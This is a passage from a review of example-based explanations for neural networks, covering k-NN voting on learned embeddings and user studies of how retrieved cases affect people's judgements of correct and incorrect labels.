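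On Fashion-MNIST, as on MNIST, the k-NN vote was often more accurate than ResNet18, and the middle layers did best. On CIFAR-10 it never beat the network and matched it only with layers 16 and 19. With layer 15, its accuracy fell sharply. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The comparison also sets k-NN's results for every combination of layer and $k$ against a single accuracy for the network. Picking the best combination on the test images would overstate the method's accuracy on new ones. Choosing it on separate images would solve this.

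Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, tested the idea on text and did report the figures. They trained three language models of moderate size on two tasks. In ToxiGen, the model decides whether a statement is toxic, with 6,980 statements for training and 940 for testing. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with about 549,000 pairs for training and 9,824 for testing. They then took the embedding from the layer before the output, averaged it over the words of the text, and let the five nearest training texts vote. The percentages of correct predictions were as follows:

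| Language model | ToxiGen, network | ToxiGen, k-NN | e-SNLI, network | e-SNLI, k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.9 | 81.6 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.8 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4 | 81.4 | 90.9 | 90.2 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the largest loss is 0.8 percentage points. Values of $k$ from 1 to 9 gave similar results in early experiments. So on these tasks, five cases can replace the output layer with almost no loss of accuracy.

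With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, switching from the network's predictions to k-NN raised accuracy but reduced the share of toxic statements found from 73.9 to 68.3 per cent. Accuracy rose because k-NN gave fewer false alarms. A website that mainly wants to catch abuse would be worse off after the switch.

Su and colleagues also tried four larger models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which they did not train on the tasks. Asked directly whether the statements in ToxiGen were toxic, Llama 2 was right 61.2 per cent of the time, while k-NN on its embeddings was right 82.0 per cent of the time. This comparison is weak evidence about replacing an output layer, because k-NN had thousands of labelled examples and the model had none. Su and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings and had k-NN search its logits, because searching the raw embeddings could make performance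 much worse. Two texts are then neighbours if they have similar class scores, even if they are about different things. The neighbours' vote may be accurate, but the cases explain little, for the same reason that cutting an image network at the logit makes a poor twin.

### What the cases settle

When the neighbours vote, they are the reason for the prediction. If the vote is three to two, deleting or relabelling one of the three majority cases can reverse the outcome, whereas deleting a case from a twin's case base can change only the explanation. Someone who objects to a k-NN decision can therefore argue that a stored case is mislabelled or should not count, and the system can recompute the decision at once.

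This holds only if the user sees all the cases that vote. Su and colleagues give the example of a ToxiGen statement that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The statement and its nearest neighbour are both labelled "harmful", but the vote of all five neighbours was "benign". A user who saw only the nearest case would have thought that the system contradicted itself. Reading all five cases is easy when they are short statements, but not when they are scientific papers. Su and colleagues describe this as a choice between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity: a system can use many cases and show them all, use many and show a few, or use only a few.

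The problem is clear in their other two interpretable models. One groups the training texts of each class into a cluster and gives a new text the label of the cluster with the nearest centre. This rule is simple, but a complete explanation would have to show every text in the cluster, which on ToxiGen means 1,800 or 5,180 statements. The other is a decision tree in which at least 20 texts vote in every leaf.

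Su and colleagues also measured how many training texts one would have to remove to change a prediction. They removed a text's neighbours one at a time, nearest first, counting only those with the predicted label, until the vote changed:

| Model on DeBERTa embeddings | Median removed, ToxiGen | Median removed, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 211 | 77.5 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 6,377 | 140,523 |

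The k-NN model predicts from the votes of only five texts, but if those five were removed, a great many others would usually vote the same way. The prediction therefore rarely depends on any one of the five cases shown. Yadav and Chaudhuri found something similar when they removed the nearest images and retrained a network, but Su and colleagues kept the embedding fixed. They point out that the language model had learned from every training text, including those they removed, so deleting a person's data would still leave a trace of it in the embedding.

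The embedding remains opaque. Su and colleagues state that their explanations are faithful to the k-NN model and not to the original network, but even for the k-NN model they explain only the last step, the vote among neighbours. Suppose a language model has learned to associate the name of a minority group with abuse. It might then place a harmless sentence mentioning the group among insults, and the vote would label the sentence toxic. Seeing the five insults would give a reader good reason to suspect what had happened, which the network's output alone would not. But the reader could not tell whether the name, the grammar or the subject had put the sentence there, because the system does not show why two texts are close.

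The flight twin explains more in this respect because each of its weights belongs to a named column. Islam and colleagues make the same criticism of Kenny and Keane's twins, whose weights apply to abstract features taken from the network rather than to anything a user would recognise. Rudin's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form after the test on text and images. The output layer could be replaced, but the layers that compute the embedding are still a black box, and the accuracy of the vote depends on them.

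Su and colleagues did not test their cases on users and assume that people will see why the retrieved texts are relevant. They cite work by Liu and colleagues in which the nearest images in a network's embedding did not always match what people judged to be similar. In that work, training the embedding on human judgements improved both the match and people's decisions.

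## How retrieved cases change people's judgements

A twin is meant to help people judge a network's predictions, and only tests on people can show whether its cases do that. The Dublin group that developed twin-systems has run most of these tests. In its studies, participants see images that a network has labelled, some correctly and some incorrectly, and rate how correct each label is. A useful explanation should help them tell the right labels from the wrong ones.

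### Digits that everyone can read

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 English speakers recruited online. Participants saw handwritten digits from MNIST, each with the network's label, and rated how much they agreed that the label was correct and that it was reasonable, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). One group also saw the three labelled training images that the twin had retrieved. The other group saw three unrelated labelled digits instead, so that both groups had similar displays.

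The network misclassifies only about 1 per cent of digits, so the researchers collected errors from several runs and varied how many of these errors each participant saw. In the high-error experiment, 165 people each saw 30 digits, of which 3, 30 or 60 per cent had wrong labels. In the low-error experiment, 184 people each saw 25 digits, of which 4, 12, 20 or 28 per cent had wrong labels.

The cases made no reliable difference to the ratings of right labels. In the experiment on high error rates, these averaged 4.73 with cases and 4.67 without. But wrong labels seemed more correct to the people who saw cases:

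| Experiment | Rating of wrong labels, with cases | Rating of wrong labels, without cases | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High error rates | 1.82 | 1.62 | 0.31 |
| Low error rates | 1.40 | 1.24 | 0.41 |

The effect size in the last column is Cohen's $d$, calculated from the published means $M$ and standard deviations $s$ of the two groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1-M_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}.$$

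If ratings follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.31 means that a random person who saw cases rates the wrong labels higher than a random person who did not about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. All the averages are well below the midpoint of 3, so participants in both groups still recognised most errors as errors.

An earlier experiment by the same group, with 6 of 30 digits mislabelled, gave the same result. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, then reported three studies with error rates from 3 to 60 per cent and concluded that cases lead people to see errors as "less incorrect". These are probably the same three experiments, so they should count as one body of evidence, not a replication.

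The experiments measure the effect of showing people similar-looking examples with the predicted label, but they do not test whether taking feature weights from the network makes any difference to people. A participant who saw a "6" labelled "0" also saw either three zeros that resembled it or three unrelated digits. Three zeros chosen by a plain pixel search might have been just as persuasive.

Participants also rated errors as more correct when they saw more of them. The average rating was 1.23 at an error rate of 3 per cent, 1.93 at 30 per cent and 1.99 at 60 per cent, a much larger change than the cases produced. Ford and colleagues call this counterintuitive. The materials may explain part of it, because an error rate of 3 per cent meant a single error in 30 digits, and the average would be low if that error was obvious. This can't be the whole explanation, because ratings in the other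 experiment also rose by 0.27 between 12 and 20 per cent, or three and five errors.

### Trust and the error rate

After rating the digits, participants answered questions about their trust in the system and their satisfaction with it. The questionnaires came from an explainable AI research programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The cases had no significant effect on either measure, but the error rate clearly affected trust. Participants who saw the fewest errors were the most confident in the system, averaging 4.28 at an error rate of 3 per cent and 4.43 at 4 per cent. They also found it more predictable or more reliable than the other groups did.

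The lowest error rates in the experiments were 3 and 4 per cent and the next was 12 per cent, so trust could have started to fall anywhere in between. The experiments therefore do not support estimates as precise as those of Ford and colleagues, who put the start of the fall at about 4 per cent, and Kenny and colleagues, who put it at 3 per cent. Every group saw some errors, so the results also cannot show how much a single error reduces trust. They do show that people who can check the labels themselves notice a system that is wrong one time in eight and trust it less.

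It is sensible to trust a system less when it makes more errors, and a good explanation would strengthen that reaction by raising trust in an accurate system and lowering trust in an inaccurate one. Ford and colleagues found no such interaction between cases and error rates. They conclude that cases affect how people see single predictions but do not "explain away" a system's failures. They chose the number of participants to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small effect on trust.

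Explanations of why a program makes errors may do more than retrieved cases. Ford and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people saw the output of a program that supposedly detected camouflaged soldiers in photographs. People began to distrust the program as soon as they thought it was making errors, unless they were told why it made them. A twin's cases don't explain why an error arose. Participants see three zeros next to a "6" and have to work out that the training data contain zeros that look like sixes.

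### Understanding or persuasion

Ford and colleagues suggest that participants gave errors higher ratings because the cases show the model working consistently from badly labelled or misleading data. On this view, a person who sees that some of the training zeros look like sixes understands how the mistake came about and judges it less harshly. Another interpretation is that participants treat three images labelled "0" as three more reasons to believe the digit is a zero, which moves them a little closer to a false belief.

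The two questions that participants answered help to distinguish understanding from persuasion. A person who understands an error without being persuaded by it should rate the label as more reasonable but no more correct. In both experiments, however, ratings of correctness for wrong labels rose, while ratings of reasonableness did not reliably rise. In the earlier experiment, reasonableness ratings rose for only one type of error. These results favour persuasion, although Ford and colleagues doubt that the reasonableness question is a robust measure, because people may have interpreted "reasonable" in different ways.

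The larger the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong labels, the better people tell them apart. In the experiment on high error rates, this gap was $4.73-1.82=2.91$ with cases and $4.67-1.62=3.05$ without. The cases were meant to help people tell right labels from wrong ones, but made them slightly worse at it.

The loss is small because everyone in the study had been reading digits since childhood. It would matter more if people depended on the cases. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a scan and sees three similar scans with the network's diagnosis has less knowledge of their own to check the cases against.

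Other tasks would measure understanding more directly than ratings do. In the study *Won't you see my neighbor?*, participants predicted whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly, and also said which class they thought was right. The researchers examined the effect of showing them the picture's nearest neighbours in the classifier's latent features. Predicting a network's mistakes requires learning something about the network, which merely agreeing with it does not. Buçinca and others measured how well people judged the fat content of dishes from photographs with help from an AI model. Explanations improved people's performance, including those that consisted of four photographs of similar dishes. Cases can therefore help people reach better answers, even though they did not do so with MNIST.

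### Digits that most people cannot read

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested what happens when people know little about the data. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged 21 MNIST digits and 21 digits in the Kannada script. The network had classified 12 digits in each set correctly and 9 wrongly. Ford and Keane matched the two sets for how much the images differed from the average image of their class, and half of the participants started with each script. Before each set, participants saw the average image of every digit with its name. Each digit then appeared with the network's label and the twin's three nearest neighbours.

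| | MNIST | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels identified as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of cases for right labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of cases for wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on right labels | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on wrong labels | 15.4 | 15.4 |

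The gap between ratings of right and wrong labels was 2.65 for MNIST and only 1.11 for Kannada. To calculate the percentages, Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it. They seem to have left out ratings of 3, because the Kannada percentage is based on 1,097 ratings, while 96 participants rating 12 right labels gave 1,152. If ratings of 3 count as failing to identify the label, the 90 per cent falls to 86. The 43 per cent probably leaves them out as well, which would mean that most people who gave a wrong Kannada label a rating other than 3 accepted it.

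Ford and Keane conclude that cases help people judge correct labels in an unfamiliar domain but do not help them find errors. The study cannot support either conclusion, because every participant saw cases for every digit and there was no comparison group that saw only the labels. The cases may have raised the 43 per cent, lowered it or left it unchanged, and the MNIST results make it quite possible that they lowered it. The study does show how much people's own knowledge matters when they use a twin, since the same kind of explanation accompanied very different success rates.

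Participants rated the cases as most helpful for correct labels in a script they could read, which is where they needed them least. Ford and Keane suggest that these ratings reflect how easy the task was. If so, a high helpfulness rating is weak evidence that an explanation helped. Trust did not differ reliably between the two scripts, although people missed far more errors in Kannada.

### Choosing cases that expose errors

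These results led the group to change which cases people see. Courtney Ford's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), proposed the Altered Neighbours Method, which adapts the explanation instead of relying on the usual nearest neighbours. It is meant to help people who face errors by the network or lack expertise. Ford and Keane's later method, FGNS, has the same aim and shows people typical members of the predicted class.

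In 2025, Ford and Keane tested FGNS on 98 people who judged 36 Kannada digits, half of them with wrong labels. The digits came from six classes that the network often confused. One group saw the neighbours that COLE-HP retrieved, and the other saw the FGNS examples.

| | COLE-HP neighbours | FGNS examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
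| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The gap between ratings of right and wrong labels grew from 1.52 to 1.84. The effect size for wrong labels is about 0.6, which is larger than the effect of cases in the MNIST experiments and in the opposite direction. The gain of five percentage points means that people judged about two more of the 36 digits correctly. They also worked faster. Trust, satisfaction and ratings of helpfulness did not change significantly. Ford and Keane note that this may be good, because people made better judgements without becoming overconfident in the system.

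The two methods have different effects because they choose cases differently. Suppose the network reads a badly written "6" as a "0". The image's nearest neighbours among the training zeros are the ones that look most like the "6", so they make the mistake harder to notice than typical zeros, which look less like it. The nearest neighbours better reflect how the network handles the image, but they are less useful to a person checking the label.

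The study does not show that either method is better than no explanation. COLE-HP's cases may have made people worse at spotting Kannada errors, as they did with MNIST. If so, FGNS might only have removed that harm. FGNS examples also depend little on the query, so a printed chart with three typical examples of each digit might work just as well. A fair test would add a group with such a chart and a group with only the labels.

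### Marking parts of an image

People may also misjudge a label because they do not know which part of the picture led to it. In 2023, Kenny and colleagues tested their highlighting algorithm on 163 people. Each participant saw 24 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified wrongly, and 8 that it had classified correctly as a check on attention. Every photograph came with a similar training image. For 12 of the misclassified photographs, boxes also marked an important part of the photograph and the matching part of the training image.

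The researchers divided the 24 errors into two sets, A and B. One group of participants saw boxes on set A, and the other saw them on set B. Both groups were needed because people generally rated the labels in set B as more correct. Kenny and colleagues note that, taken alone, the ratings from the group that saw boxes on set B would have suggested that boxes always make errors seem more correct, and the other group's ratings would have suggested the opposite.

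Their main comparison, however, does not measure the effect of boxes, because it compares two sets of different photographs that were both shown with boxes. They report that errors in set B received an average rating of 1.93, against 1.77 for errors in set A, a statistically significant difference ($p=0.03$). The difference may only reflect that the labels in set B looked more plausible.

The evidence for boxes comes from an analysis that they devised after seeing the results. Participants had given 7 of the 24 wrong labels fairly high ratings, so Kenny and colleagues treated those photographs as ambiguous. One of them is a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network labelled "lemon". For the four ambiguous photographs in set B, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. A one-tailed test gave $p=0.036$, which corresponds to about 0.07 in the more usual two-tailed test. Two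 sets and two types of photograph allow four such comparisons. If boxes had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach $p<0.05$ is

$$1-0.95^4 \approx 0.19.$$

Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting calibrates people's judgements of ambiguous classifications, and that whole cases alone do not. This is plausible for the pie. A box around the lemon shows that the network responded to something really in the picture, so a rating near the middle of the scale seems more appropriate than a low one. But the result is only suggestive, because it rests on four photographs and a grouping chosen afterwards. The study also had no group without cases, so it cannot show that whole cases have no effect.

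As in the MNIST experiments, people rated a wrong label as more correct. The change counts as calibration for the pie and as persuasion for the "6" because the label "lemon" is partly true and the label "0" is not. To separate calibration from persuasion, a study would need an independent measure of how well each label fits, for instance from people who had seen neither the network's label nor its explanation.

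### Cases for and against a prediction

In the studies so far, every case a participant saw supported the network's prediction. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson of Indiana University tested what happens when people also see a case with the opposite outcome. They analysed the answers of 89 people who used a program that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The program was a case-based reasoner with no network, so the nearest case was the actual reason for its prediction.

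Each participant went through 12 predictions. Some displays showed only the most similar stored case, others added a table or a short text comparing it with the new case, and the rest showed two cases, the most similar person over the limit and the most similar person under it. After each prediction, participants rated how good the information was for assessing the system's decision, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

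Adding the opposing case lowered ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points out of five on each question, compared with the table. Adding a table or text to the nearest case made no significant difference, and neither did a version of the program that asked questions one at a time so that users could follow its search. Gates and colleagues conclude that the retrieved case itself provides most of the explanation. Most of their participants were young and well educated, and about 90 per cent had a background in science or engineering, so others might react differently.

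The ratings do not show which display led to better judgements. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and participants did not know which, so a display that made people less convinced may have been more useful. Yet none of the four displays received a negative rating overall. Gates and colleagues found that ratings depended on whether the prediction was wrong. The pattern suggested lower ratings for wrong predictions, but they left the direction for further study.

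In earlier experiments, Doyle and others tested explanations in three domains: hospital admission for children with lung infections, an online clinic, and blood alcohol. Showing people the nearest case with a different outcome had little effect overall, but they found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong. The experiments also tested showing a case between the query and the decision boundary, an idea Cunningham and Nugent later discussed. People preferred such cases for the lung infection decisions, but preferred the nearest case in the other two domains.

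*Probable-Class Nearest-Neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* takes this further by showing people neighbours from several of the classes that an image classifier considers most probable. A second model compares the image with these neighbours and adjusts the classifier's confidence in each class. The paper reports that both the classifier and the people using it became more accurate. For the "6" that a network called a "0", a twin that retrieves only zeros leaves out the cases that would reveal the mistake. This method could show the nearest sixes beside the nearest zeros, and a person would see at once which set fits better.
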